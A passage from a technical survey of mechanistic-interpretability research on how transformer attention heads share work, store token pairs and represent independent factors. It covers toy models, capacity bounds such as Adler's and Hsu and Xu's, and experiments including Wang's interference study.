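Heads can also share work so that the answer depends on which heads are active. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda give an example in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) with two heads, X and Y, and three possible answers, A, B and C. When X is active, it adds 1 to the score of A, 2 to B and −2 to C. When Y is active, it adds 1 to A, −2 to B and 2 to C.

| Active heads | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Answer |
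|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 1 | 2 | −2 | B |
| Y only | 1 | −2 | 2 | C |
| X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |

The same code would work for three skip-trigrams that begin with [0]. The QK circuits can make both heads attend to [0] from one current token, only X from a second, and only Y from a third. When a head is inactive, it attends to a token where it writes nothing. Each head contributes to two of the three patterns, and one pattern requires the sum of both heads' outputs.

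Removing a head from this code does more damage than removing a duplicate. Multiplying all the scores by 5 makes the answers confident. With X and Y active, A then has a probability above 0.999. Without X, that probability falls below 0.01 and the model confidently answers C. A researcher who saw only Y's output in this context would conclude that Y promotes the wrong answer.

The scheme extends to more heads. Let every non-empty set $T$ of heads stand for one answer, and let each head in $T$ add $1/\sqrt{|T|}$ to that answer's score, where $|T|$ is the number of heads in the set. When the heads in a set $S$ are active, the answer for $T$ receives

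$$\frac{|S\cap T|}{\sqrt{|T|}},$$

which is largest when $T=S$. Four heads could in this way distinguish 15 patterns. The lead over the runner-up shrinks as the sets grow, so the model would need larger weights to stay confident.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers some preliminary evidence on whether training finds such a code. The evidence comes from a two-layer model without MLPs, whose second layer had eight heads, each only 8 numbers wide. Each input contained two labeled examples followed by a query, and the model had to give the query's label. Late in training, the second-layer heads attended from the query to the matching label and copied it, which amounts to one skip-trigram for each of 12,800 classes.

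Averaged over many inputs, the eight heads looked identical, and each put about 0.8 of its attention on the correct label. On individual inputs, their attention could differ considerably. Sharpening one head's softmax made that head put more weight on whichever label it already favored. This improved performance when all other heads in the layer were removed, but often made the whole model worse when all heads were active.

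The heads had evidently adjusted to one another, which average attention patterns would not have revealed. The paper attributes this to superposition but calls the suggestion somewhat speculative. A more modest explanation is that the heads correct one another's errors. Sharpening a head makes its mistakes larger on inputs where it favors the wrong label, and the other heads have adapted only to the smaller mistakes it made before. Heads could depend on one another in this way even if there were no more units of attention than heads.

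### Trying to undo the mixing

If a few heads share many patterns, a wider layer might separate the patterns again. *Gated Attention Blocks* tested this on the skip-trigram task. One of its models had four heads and learned five patterns that all began with [0]. The study counted a pattern as belonging to a head if the model still ranked the right token first no matter which of the other heads were removed. By this test, four of the five patterns each belonged to a single head. The fifth, [0] … [4] → [9], depended on all four heads.

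That is much less spreading than Anthropic reported in May, and it fits better with the July remark that trained heads divide the patterns. But a pattern that passes the test may still need a second head, because the test can miss a canceling head. The test uses prompts in which the pattern is present, where the July algorithm's predicting head gives the right answer alone. The canceling head matters when [0] is absent, because it stops the model from making the same prediction.

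To separate the patterns, the study trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the outputs of the original four. Each replacement head has a gate for every pair of tokens,

$$g_{ij}^h=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,\;q_i^h k_j^h)\bigr),$$

and the layer multiplies the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ by this number. Here $q_i^h$ and $k_j^h$ are single numbers that head $h$ computes from the two tokens. Training penalizes the layer for opening several heads' gates on the same pair:

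$$\text{penalty}_{ij}=\Bigl(\sum_h (g_{ij}^h)^{0.6}\Bigr)^{1/0.6}.$$

One fully open gate adds a penalty of 1, while two half-open gates together add about 1.59, so the penalty is lower when the information goes through one head. The study held the size of the value and output weights fixed because the layer could otherwise avoid the penalty by combining tiny gates with very large output weights.

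In the replacement layer, every pattern belonged to one head. The method also worked for a two-head model with three patterns and a three-head model with four. However, the replacement for the five-pattern model had eight heads, enough for each pattern to have its own. The study did not extensively compare this replacement with eight ordinary heads, or with gates but no penalty, so the additional heads may account for much of the separation. It also did not show that the replacement computes its outputs the same way as the original layer.

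Applying the method to a real language model is harder because nobody knows the correct list of patterns to check the result against. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained wide replacement layers on a real model's attention with a different penalty. They found some interpretable heads but ran into training difficulties they could not resolve.

The gate penalty also does nothing to discourage some kinds of sharing. A reader of *Gated Attention Blocks* proposed an example with three copying tasks, each moving twice as much information as one head can carry. Three heads can do all of them if heads 1 and 2 handle one task, 2 and 3 another, and 3 and 1 the last. With six heads, each task could have its own pair. But in both arrangements two heads attend to the same token whenever a task occurs, so the penalty is the same and does not push training to separate the tasks.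 The reply to the comment acknowledged this, and also that the method misses patterns spread over heads in different layers.

Heads can also share work by attending to different source tokens for the same current token, an idea the study credits to Greenspan and Wynroe. This would happen if two heads ranked the source tokens in opposite orders. Suppose [P], [Q] and [R] all help to predict the next token. One head attends most strongly to [P], then [Q], then [R], and the other has the reverse order. If any two of the three are present, each head attends to a different one, and no information is lost to averaging within a head. The gate penalty then does not apply, because the two heads are attending to different tokens.

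If only one source token is present, both heads attend to it, so the two would look like duplicates on some prompts and specialists on others. Even the apparent specialization may make no functional difference. If both heads write the same thing when they read a given token, a single head could produce the same sum by splitting its attention evenly between the two tokens and writing twice as strongly.

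### Five units of attention in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) returned to the hypothesis in January 2024 with a model that has a known number of attention units. Jermyn, Olah and Tom Conerly first defined five "true" heads, each with a fixed random OV matrix $W^i$ in which most entries were zero. For each training example, they generated a random residual stream $X$ and a random sparse attention pattern $A^i$ for every true head. The target output was

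$$Y=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{5}A^iXW^i\Bigr),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The model had to approximate this output with two heads. It received the five attention patterns and learned a table of ten numbers $m_{hi}$, which it used to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices:

$$\hat A^h=\sum_i m_{hi}A^i,\qquad \hat W^h=\sum_i m_{hi}W^i.$$

The ten numbers give each true unit $i$ a direction $m_i=(m_{1i},m_{2i})$ in a plane whose axes are the two heads. Multiplying out the sum over the two heads gives the output before the ReLU:

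$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\hat A^hX\hat W^h=\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,A^iXW^j.$$

The terms with $i=j$ are the true units, and they have the right strength if every $m_i$ has length 1. The other terms are interference, in which the model moves unit $j$'s information along unit $i$'s attention pattern. They would all vanish if the five directions were perpendicular, but a plane can contain only two perpendicular directions. For five directions of length 1, the squares of the dot products between different units average at least 0.375. Typical interference terms therefore have coefficients of around 0.6, which is large compared with the true units' coefficient of 1.

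Sparsity makes such interference tolerable. When unit $i$ attends to nothing, its pattern carries no errors. Anthropic found that the OV matrices had to be sparse too, and that with dense ones the model tended to show no signs of superposition. Sparse OV matrices probably help because their errors mostly land on output coordinates where the target is zero, and the ReLU erases negative errors there. With dense matrices, every unit writes to every coordinate, so the errors are added to the true output.

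Anthropic plotted the learned directions and found that their geometry strongly resembled that of features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In those earlier models, Elhage and colleagues had seen features form regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra, and suspected that this was partly specific to the toy model. The shapes do change with the setup. The May 2023 notes report cleaner geometry when more features share the space or training lasts longer. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one quadratic training objective favors a single large group of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms several small shapes. It also reports that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles instead.

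Overlap can be much less even than in a regular shape. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a toy model in which one head has to match pairs of features. The head could represent five pairs without overlap, and the data contained between five and ten. Singular vectors divide the head's matching computation into independent channels of decreasing strength. Most channels still represented one pair each, while the surplus pairs mostly shared the weakest channel, where the head could confuse them with one another. The pairs that produced the highest attention scores had their own channels, so importance helped predict which features would share.

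He et al. cite Anthropic's five-unit model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. The model satisfies both of their conditions, since its two heads together represent five units. But it receives the correct attention patterns as inputs, so it never has to compute where to attend. Its mixed patterns can also contain negative weights, which softmax cannot produce. The experiment shows that two heads can usefully approximate five when their patterns mix freely, which is a weaker result than showing that a transformer can learn to do so from tokens.

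The same simplification affects what one can predict about the individual heads. The output depends on the directions $m_i$ only through their dot products, so rotating all five by the same angle changes neither the output nor the loss. The data can therefore determine how the units lie relative to one another, but not how much of each unit ends up in head 1. In a real transformer, softmax acts on each head's scores separately, so rotating a mixture of heads generally changes the output, and some ways of dividing the units between heads may work better than others.

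## How many token pairs a layer's heads can store

Anthropic's five-unit model was given its attention patterns. In a transformer, each head computes its pattern from queries and keys of limited width, which limits how many tokens a layer can match with the right targets. Micah Adler's *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, estimates that limit. Adler concludes that several narrow heads can store more token pairs than one wide head, even when no token needs to attend to two places at once. Vaswani and colleagues gave a different reason for using several heads, which was to avoid averaging.

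### The task and the budget

A fixed directed graph on $m$ items specifies which item should attend to which. The layer receives any subset of the items as context and has to find each item's targets within it. The graph is not in the input, so the layer has to store it in its weights. Adler focuses on permutation graphs, in which every item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one item.

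Each item has an embedding of $d$ numbers. (Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream, not of a head.) The layer has $h$ heads with queries and keys of width $d_k$, and its budget is the total

$$D_K = h\,d_k.$$

The number of query and key weights depends only on the number of heads times the width of each head, so one head of width 64 has as many of these weights as four heads of width 16.

The simplest version of the model has no softmax and no values. Each head scores a pair of items by the dot product of the first item's query and the second item's key. The layer classifies a pair as in the graph if its highest score across heads exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the layer added the scores instead, the heads' QK matrices would sum to one matrix of rank at most $D_K$, and a single head of width $D_K$ could compute the same scores. Several heads can therefore have an advantage only if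 the layer combines their scores nonlinearly.

### Storing pairs with random signatures

Suppose first that $d=m$ and every item has its own coordinate. Give each item $j$ a random signature $w_j$, a list of $d_k$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The head uses $w_j$ as the key of item $j$, and the signature of $i$'s target as the query of item $i$. The right pair then scores exactly $d_k$, while a wrong pair scores a sum of random signs, typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size.

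With $d_k=100$, the right pair scores 100 and most wrong pairs score within 20 of zero. For 256 items, the chance that any wrong pair reaches a threshold of 50 is about 1%. The width needed grows only with $\log m$, and one head is enough.

When $m$ is larger than $d$, the embeddings have to overlap. Adler uses random vectors of length 1 and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $X$. Multiplying item $i$'s embedding by $X^\top$ gives its dot product with every item's embedding, which is 1 for $i$ itself and a random number of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for each other item. This approximately inverts the embedding, but the small random numbers remain as leakage. The construction has five steps:

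1. Split the $m$ sources into $m/d$ disjoint blocks of $d$ items and give each head one block.
2. Draw a random signature for every item, with a width $d_k$ proportional to $\log m$.
3. Write down the query and key matrices that each head would use if every item had its own coordinate, with zeros for all items outside its block of sources and their targets.
4. Multiply these matrices by $X^\top$, so that they work on the actual embeddings.
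5. Set the threshold to $d_k/2$.

### Why larger blocks are noisier

Leakage adds the signatures of other targets to a query, each multiplied by a random number of size about $1/\sqrt d$. If the head stores $B$ pairs, about $B$ such terms add up, so each entry of the query has an error of size about $\sqrt{B/d}$. The keys have errors of the same size. For large blocks, most of the noise in a score comes from the product of the two errors. That product is about $B/d$ for each entry, and adding $d_k$ of them with random signs gives $(B/d)\sqrt{d_k}$. The layer also has to get about $m^2$ pairs right at once, and the largest of that many random errors exceeds a typical one by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\log m}$. Therefore

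$$\text{noise}\approx\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{d_k\log m}.$$

The signal is $d_k$. To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of the signal, the head needs

$$d_k\ge c\,\frac{B^2}{d^2}\log m$$

for some constant $c$. One head that stores everything has $B=m$ and needs a width of order $(m/d)^2\log m$. With $m/d$ heads, each has $B=d$ and needs a width of order $\log m$, so the total is only $(m/d)\log m$. For 256 items with embeddings of width 32, the formula gives:

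| | One head | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per head | 256 | 32 |
| $B/d$ | 8 | 1 |
| Width per head | $64\,c\log m$ | $c\log m$ |
| Total budget | $64\,c\log m$ | $8\,c\log m$ |

The heads in this construction divide the work by input, with each responding to its own block of sources. The choice of blocks is arbitrary, because the embeddings are random and none of the roughly $10^{219}$ ways to split 256 items into eight blocks of 32 is preferable to another. The number of items and the width of the stream therefore determine roughly how many heads the layer needs, but not which pairs each head stores. Each head is also polysemantic by design, because its 32 pairs need not have anything in common.

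### A lower bound, and a gap in the argument for many heads

Adler also proves a lower bound by counting. There are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ graphs with $m'$ relations among $m$ items, and the layer needs a different setting of its weights for each. It has $2dD_K$ query and key weights. If each weight carries a fixed number of bits, then

$$D_K\ge \text{constant}\times\frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

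The same bound holds for weights of unlimited precision if their size is limited and every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin. For permutation graphs, $m'=m$ and the bound becomes a multiple of $(m/d)\log m$, so the many-head construction has the best possible scaling. In the example with 256 items, specifying a permutation takes 1,684 bits and the layer has $64D_K$ weights, so at one bit per weight $D_K$ would have to be at least 27.

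This bound depends only on the total budget, so it applies equally to one head and to many. The argument against a single head depends on the noise estimate, which covers only heads built from random signatures and the approximate inverse. Adler notes that the estimate does not rule out better designs for a single head.

When the estimate is large, a better design is easy to find. A head's QK matrix is $d \times d$, so a head of width $d$ can produce any scores that a wider head can. With $c=1$ and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives a width of 512 for the single head in the example, but a head of width 32 could compute the same scores.

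The same fact also limits what one head can store, because widening the head beyond $d$ does not help. Part of the leakage, which the noise formula omits, does not average out at any width. Its typical size relative to the signal is about $\sqrt B/d$, which is 0.18 for a block of 32 pairs and 0.5 for one head with all 256 pairs. Since the threshold is also 0.5, many wrong pairs would pass in the single head.

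The proof requires embeddings much wider than $\log m$ to make this part negligible even for the worst pair. With the unspecified constant set to 1, $d$ would have to be at least $256\log m$. Adler's experiments all use a much smaller $d$, so they test whether trained layers follow the same scaling where the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What trained layers needed

In the main experiments, Adler trained the query and key matrices by gradient descent and kept the random embeddings frozen. The number of items ranged from 64 to 512 and the embedding width from 16 to 64. Each layer had between 1 and 64 heads, in powers of two, and each context contained 16 items. Adler trained every configuration from ten random starts.

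The measure of success was F1, which combines the share of declared pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the layer finds. A budget counted as sufficient if the average F1 on new contexts reached 0.99 for at least one number of heads. F1 typically jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range of budgets. The smallest sufficient budgets fit

$$D_K\approx1.19\,\frac{m\log m}{d}$$

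with an $R^2$ of 0.944, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Three settings with embeddings of width 16 needed more than this trend. Without them the coefficient is 0.966 and $R^2$ rises to 0.992. In a further series with $m/d$ fixed at 8, Adler increased the number of items from 128 to 4,096, and the necessary budget grew only slowly, roughly with $\log m$ from 512 items onward.

The best number of heads fit $1.65\,m/d-6.64$, with an $R^2$ of 0.824. This rule is rougher and fails at low compression, giving slightly less than zero heads at $m/d=4$.

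For 256 items and a width of 32, the first fit gives a budget of about 76, assuming a base-2 logarithm (the paper does not state the base), and the second gives 6.6 heads. Adler reports a width of 16 per head at the threshold. Since the number of heads was always a power of two, the closest match to the fitted budget is four heads with a total width of 64. A single head did not reach an F1 of 0.99 at any budget Adler tried, as expected if widening it beyond 32 adds nothing.

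Four heads of width 16 have 64 query directions in total, but the embeddings have only 32 dimensions, so the heads cannot all read from separate subspaces. Together they still recover the graph almost perfectly. The F1 score does not show whether each head stored its own block of pairs, as in the construction, or whether the heads shared pairs in some other way.

Adler then gave each item several targets, using 128 items with embeddings of width 32. With up to 16 targets per item, the necessary budget followed $0.46\,(m'/d)\log_2 m$, so it grew with the number of relations, not just the number of items. The best number of heads also grew roughly in proportion to the number of relations. The budget depends little on whether new relations come from new items or from more targets for the old ones.

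### Adding softmax, values and GPT-2's embeddings

In the softmax version of the model, the layer adds up the heads' attention weights and detects a pair if the sum exceeds ½. The head that stores the pair must put nearly all its weight on the target. In Adler's construction, this requirement raises the width per head to order $(\log m)^2$ and the total budget to $(m/d)(\log m)^2$. It is unclear whether the extra factor of $\log m$ is necessary. By the same noise estimate as before, a single head still needs a larger total budget, by a factor of about $(m/d)/\log m$.

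The other heads still have to attend somewhere, and they spread their weight roughly evenly. With $h$ heads and a context of $\ell$ items, they add about $(h-1)/\ell$ to every item's total. For eight heads and 16 items this is 0.44, just under the threshold. With eight items it would be 0.88, and almost every pair would pass the threshold. Adler's guarantee therefore requires a context several times longer than the number of heads. Trained heads can also avoid this problem by leaving unneeded weight on an attention sink.

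Adler again found an advantage for several heads in trained layers with softmax and a value pathway. The most realistic test used a full transformer block and frozen 768-dimensional GPT-2 embeddings of 6,144 tokens. The block had to learn a fixed permutation that assigned each token a partner. Given a query token and a context of 16 token pairs, it had to find the pair containing the query's partner and output the other token in that pair. Each pair occupied a single position, as the sum of its two embeddings, so the query needed to attend to only one position.

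At every total budget from 64 to 512, splitting the width among several heads gave higher accuracy than using one head. With several heads, accuracy rose steadily with the budget and was nearly perfect at 512, where it began to level off. With one head and a budget of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the rest stopped at about 0.81. The collapses suggest that a single head was also harder to train, so capacity may not fully explain the gap in accuracy.

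### Heads can be too narrow

A fixed budget can be split among only so many heads. In the GPT-2 test, eight heads of width 8 were too many for a total budget of 64. The trained layers in Adler's main experiments also reached the threshold with moderately narrow heads, whose widths ranged from 5 to 24 with a median of 11.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, identified a limit on narrow heads that does not depend on interference. If a head is at least as wide as the sequence is long, and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, the head can produce any pattern of positive attention weights, given suitable query and key matrices. A narrower head cannot do this for some combinations of input and pattern, because its score matrix has rank at most $d_k$, which restricts how independently it can set the scores for different tokens.

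They tested this with BERT-Large, which has a stream of width 1,024 and was pretrained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With eight heads, each head's width matches that sequence length. At a constant 336 million parameters, F1 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, was 90.89 with 8 heads, 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 85.0, 84.5 and 84.4. The decline agrees with the theory, but it is small, especially on the second test, where the reported uncertainties were 0.2 to 0.4 points.

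Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed making every head as wide as the sequence is long, whatever the number of heads. That would guarantee far more than most heads need. A head in GPT-2 small has a width of 64 and handles up to 1,024 tokens, but can still attend reliably to the previous token because that pattern follows a simple rule. In Adler's task, a width of order $\log m$ is enough because each item needs only one target to stand out. So the width a head needs depends on how complicated its attention patterns have to be.

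### Tasks that one head cannot combine

Adler's analysis concerns where heads attend. A layer may also need several heads because each head averages the values it reads. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, proved two lower bounds on the number of heads needed for this reason, and neither restricts the queries or keys.

The first task is to find both the smallest and the largest number in a list, using a separate linear classifier on the layer's output for each. A head can easily support the minimum by giving smaller numbers more attention, or the maximum by giving larger numbers more, but no single assignment of weights suits both. Any sequence of $T+1$ different numbers contains a subsequence of at least $\sqrt T+1$ numbers that only rises or only falls. So however a head weights the possible list entries, the weights rise along a long series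 of entries, which makes the minimum hard to detect, or fall along one, which makes the maximum hard to detect. The value vectors in that series then have to be distinct enough to compensate.

For lists of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $M$, a single head needs

$$d_v\,(1+p+\log_2 \ell)\ \ge\ \min\Bigl\{\bigl\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\bigr\rfloor,\ \bigl\lfloor\tfrac{n-1}{2}\bigr\rfloor\Bigr\},$$

where $d_v$ is the width of the value vectors, $p$ is the number of binary digits after the point and $\ell$ is the maximum length of a value vector. Two heads need a width of only about $8\ln M$ each, with whole-number entries.

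The difference is exponential, but it appears only for very large problems. For numbers up to about 10,000 and a list of 203, the bound for one head is 101, while the quantity on the left is about 300 for each head of the two-head solution. For numbers up to about 100 million and lists of 20,000, the bound is about 10,000, compared with about 680 for each of the two heads.

The second task is to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when a string of $n$ bits has an odd number of ones. Earlier work gave a short argument that one head with a linear classifier must fail on two bits. On the input 00, the head outputs the value vector for 0, and on 11, the vector for 1. On 01 and 10, it outputs a weighted average of the two, which lies on the line segment between them. No linear classifier can separate points on the segment from both of its ends, however wide or precise the vectors are. Two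 heads can compute XOR if one computes AND and the other computes OR.

Hsu and Xu extended this to $n$ bits and to classifiers that take the sign of a polynomial in the layer's output. The number of heads times the degree of the polynomial must be at least $n$, and they construct layers that reach this bound. For eight bits, the layer needs eight heads with a linear classifier and four with a quadratic one.

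Each of these heads outputs a vector that depends on the total number of ones, rather than handling a single bit, and only the classifier can extract the answer from the sum of these vectors. A task can therefore require several heads even when the heads don't have separate jobs. The bounds also depend heavily on what follows the layer. If a powerful enough network follows it, a single head can support almost any function, provided its vectors are wide or precise enough.

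### Interference in what a head reads

Superposition in the residual stream can also affect what a head copies. If a token's value vector contains traces of irrelevant features, the head's weighted average passes them on. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, deliberately added such interference to language models with up to 350 million parameters.

For each head and text, Wang selected the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added to each one a vector in the direction of a value from the same head at a random other position, usually in a different text. Wang set the size of the addition as a fraction of the head's median value length. Each model had a different form of attention. One could put weight on an extra position that contributes nothing, which lets a head abstain. Others had a gate that scaled each value down according to its length or its direction. At 124 million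 parameters, the loss rose as follows:

| Form of attention | Attention to altered values | Loss increase at 0.4 | Loss increase at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| With abstention | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Length gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Direction gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Abstention and direction gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 |

Abstention protects a model because its heads attend less to the altered material. The length gate works differently, since the model with this gate attended more to altered values than the standard model did, yet its loss rose less at the lower strength. At the higher strength, the additions made short vectors long enough to pass the gate, and the gated model did worse than the standard one.

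The kind of interference also matters, since signals that resemble real features can evidently do much more damage than the random errors assumed in a capacity calculation. In a version that altered the shorter half of the values at a strength of 0.4, vectors taken from other texts raised the standard model's loss by 0.48, while random noise of the same size raised it by only 0.032.

This experiment does not measure how much interference normally occurs in the models. A better indication is the 0.0089 gain from the direction gate in ordinary training at 350 million parameters, once abstention was available. Even that is uncertain, because the gate may help for reasons other than removing interference. Each variant's injection result comes from a single trained model. Wang also did not vary the number of heads, so the experiment does not show whether dividing the work among more heads would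 reduce the damage.

### What a single layer with fixed embeddings leaves out

The relations in Adler's graphs follow no rule, so the layer has to store each one separately. Many relations in text do follow rules; for example, a head that attends to the previous token covers every possible pair of neighboring tokens with one positional rule. The width this head needs does not grow with the vocabulary, so an estimate based on counting token pairs would be far too high.

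Fixed embeddings matter for the same reason. Training can shape learned embeddings around the one graph that the model needs. Adler expects learned embeddings to bring only modest savings because the lower bound still applies to them, which is true if one set of embeddings has to serve every possible graph. Suppose instead that the model only needs each letter of the alphabet to attend to the next, and the last letter to the first. If the model arranges the letters in a circle, a single head can find every letter's target by rotating the circle one step. Using several circles that turn at different speeds separates the right letter from its neighbors more clearly. For a cycle of $m$ items, this needs a head only about $\log m$ wide, far below the bound for arbitrary graphs.

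A real model also does not have to store all its associations in queries and keys. Nichani, Lee and Bietti proved that a layer of attention followed by an MLP can recall a set of artificial facts perfectly if either the attention or the MLP has enough weights. Later layers can also look up a target in several steps, which Adler's single layer cannot. The formula $(m/d)\log m$ is therefore best understood as the capacity needed for arbitrary associations that one layer has to hold in its queries and keys alone. To predict how many heads a trained model needs, one would have to count such associations in that model.

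## Whether heads keep to separate subspaces

A transformer can keep two kinds of information in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream and still compute both with the same heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows this with artificial data made of independent parts, or factors. The models represent each factor in its own subspace, but the same heads can update more than one factor.

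### Data made of independent factors

A typical factor in these experiments is a random process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step it either moves to one of the other two states, with probability $x$ each, or stays where it is, and then emits one of three tokens. Each state has a most likely token, which it emits with probability $\alpha$. A model is given only the tokens, so to predict the next one it has to estimate how likely each hidden state is.

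Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side, three of them Mess3 and two of another kind with four tokens each. They gave every combination of the five outputs its own number, from 0 to 431, and trained small transformers to predict the next number. The training data contained only these numbers, with no labels to show that a token such as 347 stood for five separate outputs.

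A model could track the five processes jointly or separately. Each process has three hidden states, so together they have $3^5=243$ possible combinations of states. Tracking them jointly means assigning a probability to each combination, which takes 242 dimensions because the probabilities must add up to one. Tracking them separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. If the processes are independent, the separate version loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

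The models learned the separate version. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, while the joint version would have needed 135. The five processes occupied orthogonal subspaces. Models with a stream of width 480, which had ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues made the processes slightly dependent, so that tracking them separately made predictions somewhat less accurate, the models still learned the separate version early and added dimensions later.

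### How attention updates one factor

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, had already worked out what attention does for a single Mess3 process. With $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.6$, seeing a state's preferred token raises the probability of that state from 1/3 to 0.6. If the following tokens are unknown, the probability falls to 0.48 after one step and 0.41 after two. Each step multiplies the distance from 1/3 by $\zeta=1-3x=0.55$, an eigenvalue of the process's transition matrix.

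An attention layer can add up such corrections from all earlier tokens. Let $\pi$ be the list of state probabilities before the model has seen anything, and $b(z)$ the list after it has seen only token $z$. At position $d$, the estimate is

$$\pi+\sum_{n\ge 0}\zeta^{\,n}\,\bigl(b(z_{d-n})-\pi\bigr).$$

The QK circuit supplies the weight $\zeta^n$, which depends only on distance, and the OV circuit supplies the correction for each token. Piotrowski and colleagues found both in a trained one-layer model. Its attention fell off with distance at the predicted rate, and its OV circuit wrote in three directions, one for each token. The sum of the weighted corrections only approximates the correct probabilities, and the MLP after the attention layer converted it into nearly correct ones.

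If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative. With $x=0.5$, for example, the hidden state changes at every step, so evidence for a state one step ago counts against it now, and evidence from two steps ago counts for it. A single head can't produce these alternating signs because softmax weights are never negative. In the experiments, one-head models did worse on such data. In two-head models, the heads wrote corrections in opposite directions, and the difference between their contributions followed the predicted alternation.

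Two heads can implement a single factor. In the theory's neat version, one head attends at even distances and the other at odd distances, but the data determine only the difference between the two heads' attention patterns. If both heads attend slightly more to the same token by the same amount, the increases cancel.

### Two factors and two heads

The same freedom exists when there are two factors. Suppose factors A and B have eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.2. The current token's embedding can supply its own correction, so the heads only need to write corrections for earlier tokens. For a token $n$ places back, the layer must write the correction for A with weight $0.4^n$ and the correction for B with weight $0.2^n$.

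One solution gives each factor its own head. Head 1 attends with weights $0.4^n$ and writes only about A, while head 2 attends with weights $0.2^n$ and writes only about B. In another solution both heads write about both factors:

| Tokens back | Head 1, separate | Head 2, separate | Head 1, mixed | Head 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
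| 3 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.028 |

In the mixed solution, both heads write the correction for A with a positive sign. For B, head 1 writes the correction with a positive sign and head 2 with a negative sign. Adding the two mixed columns gives the required weights for A, and subtracting the second from the first gives those for B. In both solutions, each head puts its remaining attention on a start token that contributes nothing. The two solutions produce the same layer output for every input, so nothing later in the model can depend on which one training found.

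There are solutions in between. Head 1 could attend with weights $0.2^n$ and write about both factors, while head 2 attends with weights $0.4^n-0.2^n$ and adds what is still missing for A. In general, let $a_h(n)$ be the attention of head $h$ to the token $n$ places back, and let $g_{hk}$ be the strength, positive or negative, with which it writes that token's correction for factor $k$. With $\lambda_k$ as the factor's eigenvalue, the task requires only that

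$$\sum_h g_{hk}\,a_h(n)=\lambda_k^{\,n}$$

for every factor and distance. One can remix the heads in any reversible way and compensate in the strengths, as long as no attention weight becomes negative.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found three regimes in trained models: a head may specialize in one factor, several heads may together implement one factor, or one head may contribute to several. In all three regimes, the subspaces for the factors themselves can be perfectly orthogonal.

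Removing a head affects the two solutions in the table differently. If the heads are separate, removing head 2 eliminates the update for B and leaves A unchanged. If they are mixed, removing it lowers A's weight on the previous token from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises B's from 0.2 to 0.3. In the mixed case, a researcher would correctly conclude that head 2 affects both factors, but would be wrong to infer that the model computes them jointly.

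### Effective subspace attention

The heads in the mixed solution are hard to interpret from their attention patterns because neither pattern falls off at the rate of either factor. Head 1's weights shrink to 33% of their value from the first step to the second and to 36% from the second to the third, and neither ratio matches an eigenvalue in the data.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a given subspace. For the example, such a number is the left-hand side of the equation above,

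$$e_k(n)=\sum_h g_{hk}\,a_h(n).$$

For factor A, the quantity is 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 at the first three distances, whichever solution the model has learned. Unlike ordinary attention, it can be negative, for example at odd distances for a factor with a negative eigenvalue. It recovers what the heads compute together when their separate patterns look meaningless.

Computing it requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor. In the artificial data, this follows from the process that generated the tokens. In a language model, a researcher would first have to find the subspaces, and a wrong choice could make an orderly computation look disordered.

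### What determines the division

According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, the regime that emerges depends on the eigenvalues of the process, the number of available heads and the course of training. The effect of the eigenvalues is partly predictable. Simplex, the research organization where Shai works, published predictions for two Mess3 factors before training any models on them. The last column below gives the smallest number of heads that can meet the requirement if attention depends only on distance.

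| Eigenvalues | Heads predicted by Simplex | Smallest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | 2 |

When the eigenvalues are equal, both factors need the same attention pattern, so one head can write both corrections. When the eigenvalues are 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, one head can cover the even distances and another the odd ones. Both heads write A's correction with a positive sign, but the head for odd distances writes B's with a negative sign.

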